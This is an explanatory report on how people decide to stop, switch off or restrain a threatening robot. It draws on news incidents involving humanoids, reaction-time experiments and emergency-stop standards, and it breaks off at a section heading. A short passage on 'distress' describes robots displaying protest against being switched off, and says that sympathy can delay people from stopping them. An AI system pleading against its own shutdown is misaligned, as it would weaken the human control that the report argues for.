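# How people decide to stop, switch off or destroy a threatening robot, and the case for easy emergency stops

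## What is being decided when a robot frightens someone?

Industrial robots normally work inside guarded cells, and the people who go near them are trained, but robots in restaurants, libraries, streets and homes work around people with no training. Now and then one of these robots moves too fast, comes too close or carries on when someone expects it to stop. The person beside it then has to decide, perhaps within seconds, whether to get away, stop the machine or do something more drastic. Psychologists, robot engineers, standards committees and lawyers have each studied parts of that decision.

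Humanoid robots have made this question more urgent. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, describes more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. On average, they are 163 cm tall and weigh 66 kg. Those that walk on two legs must actively balance to stay upright, so a serious failure can make them fall on someone.

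### What a frightened person can do

People can respond to a frightening robot in six broad ways. One is to use an emergency stop, a control that a person operates to halt a machine's dangerous motion at once, overriding its other commands. An emergency stop differs from a protective stop, which the machine's own safety system triggers, for example when a sensor detects a person.

| Response | Speed | Reversibility | Risk to the person who acts |
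|---|---|---|---|
| Move away | Usually immediate, given room to move | Complete | Low, unless the robot is faster or blocks the exit |
| Command a halt, by voice or app | Seconds if the command works | Complete | Low at a distance, but a failed command uses up time |
| Press the emergency stop | One action, once the person has found and reached the control | Usually good; someone must reset the robot | Low at a remote button, higher if the button is on the robot |
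| Cut the power at a switch, plug or battery | Slower, unless the person knows the machine | Usually good, but the robot may fall or drop its load | Moderate to high for anyone standing close |
| Restrain the robot | Quick to begin, but it lasts until something else stops the motion | Good, apart from possible damage | High: hands and face are near moving limbs |
| Destroy the robot | Slow and uncertain | None | High: moving parts, debris and possibly a damaged battery |

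The ordering is rough. Someone in a narrow kitchen may have nowhere to go, and a person who moves away leaves anyone slower behind with the robot. People also combine responses. At a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, a dancing humanoid began scattering tableware, and three employees held on to it while one repeatedly tried to shut it off through an app, according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026).

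A command works only if the robot's software recognises it and acts on it. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025), a study of how bystanders talk about a robot in public settings, includes a transcript in which a robot keeps dancing after a man asks it to stop. The robot's speech system tells him he only needs to say "stop dancing". When he does, it replies 1.7 seconds later that it cannot, because it is not dancing. The dance was harmless, and the man and the two people behind him burst out laughing. If the robot had been striking someone, the same exchange would have taken several seconds without stopping it.

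An emergency stop lets a person halt a robot without discussion. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, notes that under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, a single human action triggers the stop. The person still has to get to the control. Prather and Keller point out that a button on the robot's body is always near the robot, but pressing it means touching the machine when that may be least safe. Some people will also be physically unable to reach it.

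### Feeling threatened and being in danger

Perceived threat is a person's judgement that a robot may harm them, whether or not it can. Actual danger depends on the robot's speed, weight and strength, what it is carrying, and how likely it is to fail. The two often occur together. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025), which presents a questionnaire for measuring perceived threat, gives the example of a home robot that is holding a knife and moves too quickly near someone. Most people would reasonably feel threatened by that.

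A robot can frighten people without endangering them. In *Safe Spot* (2024), an experiment with a four-legged robot, some participants found the robot threatening when it switched to the opposite direction, though such a change doesn't necessarily endanger anyone. Several blamed sudden or inconsistent movement. Prather and Keller make the same observation about humanoids, whose fast limb swings or sudden steps can feel unsafe even when they are technically safe.

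The Cupertino robot shows that a robot can be dangerous without seeming threatening. The restaurant told NBC that staff had brought it closer to a table at a guest's request, and that the limited space affected its movement. The guest evidently saw the robot as entertainment, but it was hazardous because it was so close to the table. Prather and Keller's survey of fifty specialists and laypeople suggests that this kind of mistake may be common with humanoids. Respondents thought that the human shape leads people to assume that being close to the robot is safer than anyone can guarantee.

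People act against a robot because it seems threatening, but whether they were right to act depends on how dangerous it actually was. The robot's motion is only part of what makes it seem threatening. Earlier studies that the Perceived Danger Scale draws on found that people's sense of control over a potentially dangerous thing affects how dangerous it seems, so a person who knows where the emergency stop is may feel less threatened by the same robot. Engineers have paid less attention to perceived threat than to collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

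### Two ways to get it wrong

A person who must act before knowing whether a robot is dangerous can make one of two errors. A false stop means stopping a robot that was not dangerous. A missed stop means failing to stop a dangerous robot, or stopping it too late.

| Error | What it costs |
|---|---|
| False stop | Interrupted work; embarrassment or blame for the person who pressed; sometimes an injury, if the robot falls or drops something |
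| Missed stop | Injury or death; damage that continues until somebody acts |

Escalators have had public stop buttons for decades, and they show both errors in a simpler setting than robots do. Perez describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee did. He died ten days later. A needless stop is usually the less harmful mistake, but an escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet.

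A robot keeps moving for a moment after someone presses stop, so a person who waits until it is as close as they can bear will press too late, and it will stop closer than that. In the *CALM* (2026) experiment, participants clicked a mouse button when they wanted an approaching robot to stop, and the researchers measured its distance from them only once it had stopped completely.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards which error, if any, someone made. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which dancers worked with robots while operators stood by with red stop buttons. One dancer, who had taken off their prostheses, was leaning back on cushions during a test of a robot's movement. Over about fifteen seconds, the people in the room grew uneasy. The software operator made a concerned noise and stood up, and the dancer drew in both arms. Then the robot changed direction quickly towards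 the dancer's legs, the power went off, and it froze. Nobody can now know whether it would have hit the dancer. Unlike a missed stop, a stop made in time leaves no proof that it was needed, so a person who judged well may look like one who panicked.

### Trust and overtrust

Whether someone stops a robot depends partly on how much they trust it. Human-robot trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot where it could cause them harm or loss. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) describes common usage in a similar way, and adds that trust affects how closely people watch a robot and when they intervene. An older definition by Lee and See treats trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help someone reach their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. A person can have this attitude towards a robot and still be ready to switch it off.

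Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants, which makes missed stops more likely. People may overtrust a robot because they underestimate how often it fails or how much harm a failure would do. *The Development of Overtrust* describes one way this can happen. A driver takes their hands off the wheel of a car with assisted steering, nothing happens, and they come to treat the absence of an accident as proof that the car can steer itself safely. But if a fault appears only once in a thousand trips, nearly all drivers will go months without seeing it. Undertrust means relying on a robot less than its reliability warrants, which makes false stops more likely.

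Researchers measure people's reported trust separately from their behaviour because the two often disagree. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of people working with a conversational bot where the gap was so large that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an automated adviser grew more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Participants' reported trust did not change, but their dependence on its advice rose and fell with its reliability. In *Safe Spot*, people who had met the robot in person before rated it slightly less safe than people who knew it only from videos (3.3 against 3.5), but there was no sign that they kept a different distance from it.

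Behaviour is the better guide to a decision that takes seconds, but it can also be ambiguous. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* discusses an experiment in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science. People who obey a robot in a laboratory may be doing so out of politeness to the experimenter.

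### Two meanings of "distress"

Writers on robots use "distress" to mean two things. One is the stress of a person who is frightened or hurried, which affects their attention and judgement. The other is a display by a robot, such as a sad face, a plea or a movement that looks like suffering. A designer has usually written this behaviour, and it can occur whether or not the robot feels anything. When the display includes an objection to being switched off, it is a robot's protest.

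*Believing in BERT* (2016) shows how readily people respond to a robot's display of emotion. The researchers had a robot drop an egg. In one version it didn't apologise, and in another it said "I'm sorry" and made an exaggerated sad face. At least six participants reacted visibly to the sad version, and three seemed to copy the robot's expression. Later the robot asked whether it had got the job, and one participant who turned it down thought its face looked sad, although the researchers had programmed no reaction at that point.

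People can be upset by a robot's display, or upset on its behalf even when it displays nothing. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants saw people mistreat robots, and one "felt awful for the robot". That feeling is also human stress, but it may counteract fear, because someone afraid of a robot has a reason to stop it and someone who feels sorry for it has a reason to leave it alone. The same person may feel both within a few seconds.

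### Who is standing there, and who knows where the stop is

The trained operator is in the best position to stop a robot. In the dance workshop, each robot had a person whose job was to watch it with a hand over the button, and who didn't have to look for the button or wonder whether they were allowed to press it. Co-workers share the space but have other work to do. Some will have learned where the stop is, and some will know only that a colleague knows. The Cupertino staff were co-workers. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs describes one of them holding the robot while using her phone, apparently looking for the controls.

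Customers have chosen to be near the robot, or at least to be in the building, and will probably look to the staff, whereas passers-by have made no such choice. CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026) reports on pedestrians in Manhattan who stopped at the sight of a humanoid. They could not be expected to know how to halt it. With many street robots, the person who can intervene is elsewhere. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) notes that such robots still rely on supervisors in remote control rooms, out of the public's sight.

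Children are a separate case because they may provoke the robot or be the only people there. *Walking with Robots* (2026) recounts early observations in which children discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors. Perez imagines a connected oven overheating under the control of a software agent while the only person at home is a child who has no account and doesn't understand the system. That child couldn't use a stop that requires a login, but might be able to use a red button.

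A person's role in the encounter also affects how safe they feel. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) reported that participants who played the casualty in a simulated rescue by a robot felt less safe with repeated exposure, so familiarity does not always calm people.

The operator generally knows where the stop control is, trained colleagues may know, and everyone else has to find it. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that few if any applicable standards exist for robots in public spaces, so common rules give people little help in finding the control. The experts in that project did agree to test whether each robot had a working emergency stop button.

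Operators sometimes prefer that the public not know about stop buttons. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise the buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Boston's authority ran a campaign after McCluskey's death to remind people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is a single case, and news of McCluskey's death may have taught riders as much as the campaign did.

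## What has happened when people had to stop a robot in public or at work?

Almost everything known about people stopping humanoid robots in public comes from short videos and news reports about them. Factory accidents can leave better records because employers report injuries to the authorities. The table compares six cases.

| Incident | What the robot did | Who tried to stop it, and how | What delayed them |
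|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, Cupertino, early 2026 | Hit a dining table while dancing | Three employees, by holding it and through a phone app | Working the app while dodging the robot's arms |
| Show, Xinjiang, June 2026 | Kicked a boy in the stomach | Staff, after the kick; the means are unclear | The kick was too quick to interrupt, and the boy's mother called the staff slow |
| Conference, Beijing, August 2026 | Thrashed about on the floor | Engineers, by holding it and trying to cut its power | The remote control had reportedly stopped working |
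| Shop, Saratov, 2026 | Kicked and swung at a customer | Two employees, by holding it | No known delay; the scene may be staged |
| Demonstration, Shaoxing, September 2026 | Kicked towards its operator | The operator, with a remote control | A kick sent the remote flying |
| Car factory, Austin, 2021 or 2023 | Pinned an engineer | A co-worker, with the emergency stop | No known delay |

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

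The Cupertino restaurant belongs to Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain. Its robot greets customers, dances and gives high-fives, but doesn't serve food. An employee told The Mercury News that the robot was giving its normal performance when someone accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode, according to *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026). The Daily Beast quotes the employee as saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space".

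A dancing robot at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino got so close to a table that its hands began slapping the top. *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, local television station KTVU's account of the two-minute video, describes chopsticks and sauce flying while customers laughed and filmed. One employee tried to pull the robot away and couldn't. Two more joined in, but the robot kept marching in place while they held it. According to Ngo, all three had to duck repeatedly to avoid its sauce-covered hands. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot carried on for another minute. The staff eventually deactivated it, and it froze in the middle of a dance move.

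Holding the robot limited where it could go, but the staff needed a control to stop the program that was moving its joints. The only one they visibly tried was on a phone, which one of them had to operate while also holding the robot. Joanna Stern, chief tech analyst at NBC News, said that the robot should have a kill switch but that the servers didn't seem to know how to operate it, according to The American Bazaar. It is unclear whether a stop button was within reach, so the delay may have come from the robot's design or the staff's training.

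Haidilao told NBC that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that its movements were preprogrammed. This fits the employee's account, because a robot that performs the wrong dance beside a table is still carrying out its commands, even though someone has to stop it. The company blamed the guest's request to bring the robot closer, while the employee blamed the choice of dance. Both explanations can be right, and either mistake alone might have done no harm.

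The only damage was a few spilled sauces, although The American Bazaar points out that the robot could have knocked over bowls of hot soup and burned someone. The robot was soon back at work, and ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that it was dancing more slowly and greeting visitors.

Details of this event changed as it was retold, even though it was relatively well covered. Hoodline (2026) reported that it happened in San Jose on a Tuesday in mid-March and that staff wrestled the robot to the floor. Ngo placed it in Cupertino a few weeks before the video spread, and KTVU's description of the ending does not mention a struggle on the floor.

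### When the remote control is the problem

No one has described any training that the Cupertino staff had, but even a humanoid's own operators struggled to stop it at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that the remote-control connection apparently failed, and the robot then toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to hold it down but seemed unable to switch it off right away.

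A trained operator is well placed to stop a robot only if the remote works. In most robots, an onboard computer controls the movements and the remote sends it instructions. If the connection drops, the robot may continue with its last program unless its designers have made it stop when it loses the signal.

It is uncertain whether that happened in Beijing. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) traces the clip to a visitor at the exhibition and confirms only that the stand's staff failed to calm the robot. The Italian news agency Adnkronos repeats the claim about the remote, but it also describes a video from social media. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), a machine-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "erratic thrashing" among several failures during preparations for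 the conference and a robot sports event. The entry may describe the same robot but give the wrong date, or it may describe a different robot.

Adnkronos also describes a second Beijing robot, which picked up too much speed in a running trial and couldn't stop or turn. It crashed into a protective barrier, which stopped it without anyone having to react, and fell backwards with sparks coming from its waist.

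On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand in Shaoxing, in eastern China. In adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), the robot comes towards him and kicks the remote a few seconds after he starts its program. He then dodges another movement, recovers the remote and backs away. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports instead that he avoided the first kick and lost the remote to the second. It adds that he then regained control and that nobody was hurt.

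A remote control can be used from a distance, but the engineer was standing within range of the robot's legs. For a few moments he had to avoid the robot while looking for the remote.

The cause is disputed. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) says that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor, but Khaama Press says that they have not publicly given a cause. Heute's *KI-Roboter kickt Fernsteuerung aus Hand von Entwickler* (2026) calls the event an attack, but adn Noticias notes that the footage doesn't show any intention on the robot's part. The robot ended with something like a martial-arts bow, so the kicks may have been part of a routine, and the engineer may have been standing in the robot's way. The video also doesn't rule out a stunt.

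### Kicks that were too quick to stop

A kick lasts a fraction of a second, so people have much less chance to interrupt it than a minute-long dance. Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* reports that a humanoid in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach on 1 June 2026, during a Children's Day show at the Urumqi Botanical Garden in Xinjiang. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, the robot was performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers.

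NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the boy was not seriously injured, but that his mother criticised the staff for responding slowly. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) counts about three children in the video who showed any concern, while the rest went back to enjoying the show. They may have thought the kick was part of the act, and people who think they are watching entertainment have little reason to look for a stop button.

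Many outlets identify the robot as a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, but The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) says only that people believe it is one. According to Prada's subtitle, engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article doesn't name or quote any engineer.

Infobae, an Argentine news site, describes a Unitree G1 robot that turned towards the front row during a dance, hit one child in the face with an outstretched arm and brushed another's face. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that a G1 copying human movements kicked an engineer and caused him pain.

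The worst injury in these reports happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) records that a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial-arts demonstration, and that she lost four teeth. Her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator. The OECD summary is machine-generated, but the settlement is at least some evidence beyond a video.

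An emergency stop would rarely prevent the first kick, though it might prevent a second. To protect the children in the front row, the organisers would have needed to keep them out of the robot's reach before it started.

### Holding the robot and hoping

People grab robots surprisingly often, given the risk. Infobae describes a clip from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, in which a customer shakes hands with an assistant and then offers his hand to a robot. When it doesn't respond, he pushes its shoulder. Seconds later it takes up a fighting stance and advances on him, kicking and swinging its arms, until two employees hold it still.

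This clip deserves more suspicion than most. The robot's response seems scripted, and Infobae quotes a viewer who called it pure show. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*, which seems to cover the same clip, raises the possibility that it is an advertisement or AI-generated. If the clip is genuine, the push is also a mild example of how people sometimes mistreat robots in public.

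Infobae describes another clip in which a humanoid robot, supposedly on its first day at work, flails its arms and legs, and two men hold it. Some people on social media placed the scene in Indonesia. Nobody has identified the robot or issued an official statement, and it is unclear whether the robot malfunctioned or someone was testing it.

In a laboratory clip from the same article, a robot hangs from a hook by its head while two technicians work at a computer. They enter a command, nothing happens for a few seconds, and then the robot swings its arms violently towards them. They turn it away and disconnect it before it does any damage. The hook kept the robot from walking after them or falling when they cut its power, which are both problems that people face elsewhere.

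People sometimes intervene because a robot has frightened someone, even if it isn't doing anything obviously dangerous. Jacobs mentions a video from Macau in which police officers escort a robot away after it startled an elderly woman.

### Emergency stops in factories

Infobae reports that an engineer at Tesla's car factory in Austin, Texas, was programming robots when one that handled aluminium parts pinned him and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. This description comes from witnesses who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. An official report found that someone had forgotten to switch off one of three robots, and that another worker had to press the emergency stop.

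Infobae dates the accident to 2023, but according to other reports it happened in 2021 and became public in 2023. The accounts agree about how the accident ended but differ about the injury. The report to the authorities lists a cut to the engineer's left hand rather than wounds to his back and arm.

The co-worker had a much easier decision than the staff in Cupertino. There was a button made for stopping the robot, and little risk of using it needlessly because the robot was already hurting someone. The co-worker's presence also mattered, because someone pinned by a robot may not be able to reach a button.

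Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker, died in 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan after a robot arm pinned him against another machine. People retelling the story often add that his co-workers couldn't stop the robot because they didn't know how to operate it. This is plausible, but it has circulated for decades as an anecdote, and we would need an official investigation report to establish what his co-workers knew and tried.

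### Why viral clips cannot give a rate

We can't work out from videos how often people fail to stop a dangerous robot, or how often robots become dangerous. The first requires a count of every time a robot needed stopping, including the times that ended quickly. The second also requires the number of hours robots spend near people.

They also give a distorted picture of the incidents that do occur, because people share what is funny or alarming. Suppose staff need to stop a robot 1,000 times in a year. They do it within two seconds 990 times and struggle the other ten. If one in a thousand of the quick stops and half of the struggles reach the internet, the public will see about one quick stop and five struggles. Viewers would conclude that staff usually struggle, when they do so only 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real, because people have little reason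 to share a video of a robot that stops as soon as someone presses a button.

The clips are also hard to count. The OECD entry about the kicked engineer dates from December 2025, and Infobae describes a Unitree robot kicking its operator in the groin in early 2026, but these could be the same accident. Staged scenes inflate the count, which also leaves out accidents that nobody filmed or that a company settled quietly.

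The Cupertino video, if it is genuine, shows that three adults can hold a humanoid for some time without stopping it. The restaurant's statement supports the video's authenticity. One such case is enough to show a gap in a design or a training programme, though it can't show how often the problem occurs.

The manufacturers' record is hard to interpret for similar reasons. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Mint republished, makers of humanoids said they knew of nobody their robots had seriously hurt or killed. The OECD's entry about the girl in Xiangyang appeared the following month, and most people would call the loss of four teeth a serious injury. The makers may not have known about her, or may have counted only worse injuries as serious. They can also report only the accidents that customers tell them about.

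Even if their statement was accurate, it mostly describes smaller machines and limited contact with the public. The G1 weighs 35 kg, according to Infobae. Mint reports that some newer humanoids are approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and engineers already worry about one falling on somebody. Some of the working humanoids in the makers' record have also had little chance to hurt anyone. Those of the American company Agility, for example, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

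## What makes people press stop, and how quickly can they do it?

Videos of robot accidents seldom show when someone first noticed a problem, so they are a poor guide to reaction times. Researchers in industrial safety began measuring these times in laboratories in the 1980s because robots were injuring the people who programmed and repaired them.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided a person's response into the time to perceive the movement (Tp), the time to decide what to do (Td) and the time to move a hand to the stop button (Tm). The total is

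T = Tp + Td + Tm

A robot at distance d that approaches at speed v reaches the person in d/v seconds. If it is one metre away and moves at 1.5 m/s, the person has to respond and the robot has to come to rest within 0.67 seconds. A person can also fail by mistaking a dangerous movement for a harmless one, and quick reflexes won't prevent that.

### Noticing the movement

Most reaction-time experiments test people who are watching for something to happen. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) raises the possibility that technicians busy with a task may not notice an unexpected movement at all. It cites a study of 170 cases, of which 145 involved a sudden unprogrammed start, an uncontrolled movement, or a machine that nobody had stopped.

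In a Japanese experiment, people often missed a robot's movements when they could only hear it. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, sat people beside a small industrial robot that started moving after a random delay. They had to press a key that stood in for an emergency stop. At 50 cm, they took 0.61 seconds on average when they could see the robot. When they could only hear it, they took 0.89 seconds and failed to respond 30% of the time. At 1.5 metres they missed half the starts. The room was about as noisy as an office, and Fukaya expected hearing to be even less useful in a factory.

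People responded fastest, in 0.49 seconds, when they kept a hand on the robot. One participant said the robot's movement carried their body along with it, so the movement was hard to miss. This is little help to restaurant customers, who have no reason to touch the robot.

Distraction slowed people down, especially older people. Fukaya's main experiment compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. When they only watched the robot, the older group took 0.26 seconds and the younger group 0.24. When they kept a hand on it while doing mental arithmetic, the older group took 0.44 seconds and the younger group 0.29. Three of the older people were about as quick as the young ones, so age alone is a poor predictor. With only four young participants, the exact gap is uncertain.

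*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested five students and four industrial workers, and measured how far a robot arm travelled in an unexpected movement before they responded. The arm travelled further when they had a more demanding task, when the movement began at the edge of their vision, and when the light was very dim (10 lux). Above 100 lux, extra light made no difference. A waiter carrying plates through a dim restaurant may face all three conditions at once.

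Fast movements are easier to notice. In a pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and hit a button when the arm went past its usual stopping point. They took about 0.40 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm/s, and about 0.25 seconds at 45 cm/s. The arm still overran further at the higher speed, by 10.9 cm instead of 6 cm, because the quicker reactions only partly made up for the extra speed.

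These men had practised stopping the arm and were watching for it to overrun, which it did three times in every 20 to 30 movements. Real faults are much rarer. In one of Fukaya's preliminary tests, people with a hand already on the button took 0.39 seconds to press it when the robot started within ten seconds and they had nothing else to do, and 0.61 seconds when they read a book and waited two or three minutes. Someone who has worked beside a reliable robot for months would probably take longer.

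### What makes a movement seem threatening

After noticing a movement, a person has to judge whether it is a threat, and speed matters here too. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked with a robot arm in virtual reality. As the arm's speed increased from 60 to 180 degrees per second, their average fear rating rose from 1.18 to 1.67 out of 6, and their surprise rose by a similar amount. These ratings are low even at the highest speed, perhaps because a virtual arm can't hurt anyone. The arm's size affected people's behaviour more than their reported feelings.

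Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026), in *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot*, had people load and unload a mobile robot carrying shelves. The robot's speed and path mattered most to how safe people felt, and the height of its shelves made little difference. Neither experiment tested whether people find a robot more threatening when it makes its own decisions.

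*CALM* is the most direct test of when people stop an approaching humanoid. Its 41 participants came from a university community and averaged 25 years old, and about a third had interacted with a physical robot before. Each sat in a chair while a humanoid 1.18 metres tall and weighing about 30 kg walked straight towards them from 3.5 metres away at 0.4 m/s. The researchers asked them to press a mouse button when the robot came as close as they found comfortable.

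Each participant did this eight times, in random order. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, and the room was either 2.5 or 5 metres wide. The table gives the average distance from the stopped robot to the centre of the chair. The last column combines both rooms and gives the distance within which 80% of the stops fell.

| Arm position | Reach in front of the torso | Average distance, narrow room | Average distance, wide room | 80% of stops at or within |
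|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

Holding the arms straight out added 36 cm to the stopping distance in the narrow room and 31 cm in the wide one. The effect of arm position is very unlikely to be due to chance (F(3, 302) = 36.65, p < 0.001). Comfort also fell, from about 4.2 out of 7 with the arms down to about 3.0 with them straight out.

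Part of the extra distance arises because a robot with its arms out takes up more room. But participants didn't allow for the full length of the arms. Subtracting the reach from the average distances puts the robot's outstretched hands 9 to 22 cm nearer to people than its torso was when the arms were down. The experiment can't show whether people judged the distance to the hands, the torso or the robot as a whole.

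The width of the room had no detectable effect on when people stopped the robot (p = 0.114), though 36 of the 41 said its closeness made them feel more constrained in the narrow room. Their pupils were also larger there, by 4.7 to 5.8 pixels on the eye tracker's images, or a little over a tenth. Pupils widen with attention and mental effort as well as arousal, so larger pupils don't necessarily mean more fear. People found the robot least comfortable with its arms straight out, but in the wide room their pupils were slightly smaller then than when its arms were down. That may be because they stopped the robot earlier when its arms were out, so their pupils had less time to widen.

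Asked what had influenced their decisions, 39 participants chose distance, 35 chose speed and 29 chose the sound of the robot approaching. Only 13 chose familiarity with controlling robots.

CALM measures discomfort in a safe laboratory. The robot was small and slow, a hardware emergency stop was available, and participants lost nothing by pressing the button. They also couldn't step aside, as many people would do first. At 0.4 m/s, the robot covers 20 cm in half a second, so delays in pressing and braking may have noticeably shortened the recorded distances. The comparison between arm positions is more reliable than any single distance, because those delays were probably similar in every condition.

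### Deciding to press

Someone who thinks a robot's movement is dangerous can try to stop the robot or get away from it. Fukaya argued that stopping the machine is more reliable in cramped industrial workspaces, where workers have little room to flee and may run into another hazard if they do. Moving away may be just as good when the exit is clear and the robot is slow.

Helander and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard way of describing choices made on unclear evidence, to analyse the decision to press stop. A person sees a movement that might be dangerous and presses if the evidence of danger passes some threshold. The best threshold depends on how often movements are dangerous and on how bad a false stop or a missed stop would be.

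If a missed stop would be 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, pressing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above about one in 1,000. If a manager blames staff for interruptions, making a false stop ten times as bad for them, the staff do better for themselves by waiting until the chance is above about one in 100. Helander and colleagues worried that pressure to "keep the line moving" in factories could make workers wait too long. They also cited evidence that people adjust their thresholds less than the consequences warrant, so someone who ought to press at the slightest doubt will probably wait for more evidence.

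Overtrust and a robot's protest can also delay the decision. But people may wait even when they have no particular reason to trust the robot and it doesn't object.

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to give a two-armed robot instructions such as "put the red bottle onto the white plate" and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. In two-thirds of trials, it picked up the wrong object or moved the right one to the wrong plate. The robot had eyes on a screen that turned towards whatever it was about to use. In half the trials, the pupils also showed that object or plate, like a reflection.

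| Robot's mistake | Average time to "stop", ordinary eyes | Average time to "stop", mirror eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.52 s (SD 2.77) | 4.66 s (SD 1.85) |
| Wrong plate | 15.76 s (SD 1.31) | 14.58 s (SD 2.90) |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's times varied around the average. The clock started when the robot began the whole action, so these are not pure reaction times. The wrong-plate times are long mainly because the robot had to pick up the object first.

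The differences between people are easier to interpret, because the robot moved on the same timetable for everyone. With ordinary eyes, the quickest person interrupted the wrong-object mistake after 2.45 seconds and the slowest after 12.73, about ten seconds later.

The mirror eyes saved about a second on average, but they could have saved much more. They showed the wrong plate well before the arm moved towards it, and a few participants said "stop" about ten seconds early. Most of the others seemed to notice the eyes but waited to see the arm make the mistake. That was reasonable when the worst outcome was a ketchup bottle on the wrong plate. If people also wait when an arm is moving towards someone's face, they may stop it too late.

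People can recognise a mistake much sooner than they act on it. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, filmed 23 people as a robot arm dropped a box of pasta it was supposed to put on a table. On average, their faces changed 0.5 seconds (SD 0.68) after the error became clear. All 23 said they had seen the error, though two showed no visible reaction. Nobody in this experiment had to stop the robot, and a changed expression doesn't prove that someone is ready to intervene. Still, these fast reactions suggest that the seconds of delay in Mirror Eyes came largely from deciding rather than seeing.

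Having the stop button within reach doesn't remove this difficulty. In one dance described in *Somatic Safety*, a robot arm swung down and lightly struck a dancer's back. The woman in charge of the stop button saw it and tensed her shoulders. She kept her hand over the button but didn't press it. She said afterwards that she had thought the dancer was taking risks on purpose, as part of a provocative style, but had still wondered, "should I make the decision to shut it down?"

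The dancer was delighted with that improvisation, and stopping the robot would have spoiled it. The button holder's decision not to press stop turned out well because she had read the dancer correctly, but a stranger watching the same collision would have had good reason to press it.

In the workshop's other close call, a robot replayed the wrong movement and came near a resting dancer's legs, and the button operator did press the button. She immediately said "sorry", although pressing it was her job and an onlooker remarked how close the robot had come. She later said she had worried more about shutting down the robot while a dancer was enjoying the performance. If someone whose job is to stop the robot feels the need to apologise, a customer who stops a restaurant's robot will probably feel it more strongly.

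The researchers picked these three examples from 60 recorded interactions because they illustrated the themes well, so the workshops can't show how often button holders hesitate. They do show that people in the same room can reasonably disagree about when to stop. Afterwards, the team discussed whether a robotics expert or a dance expert should hold the button.

### Reaching the control

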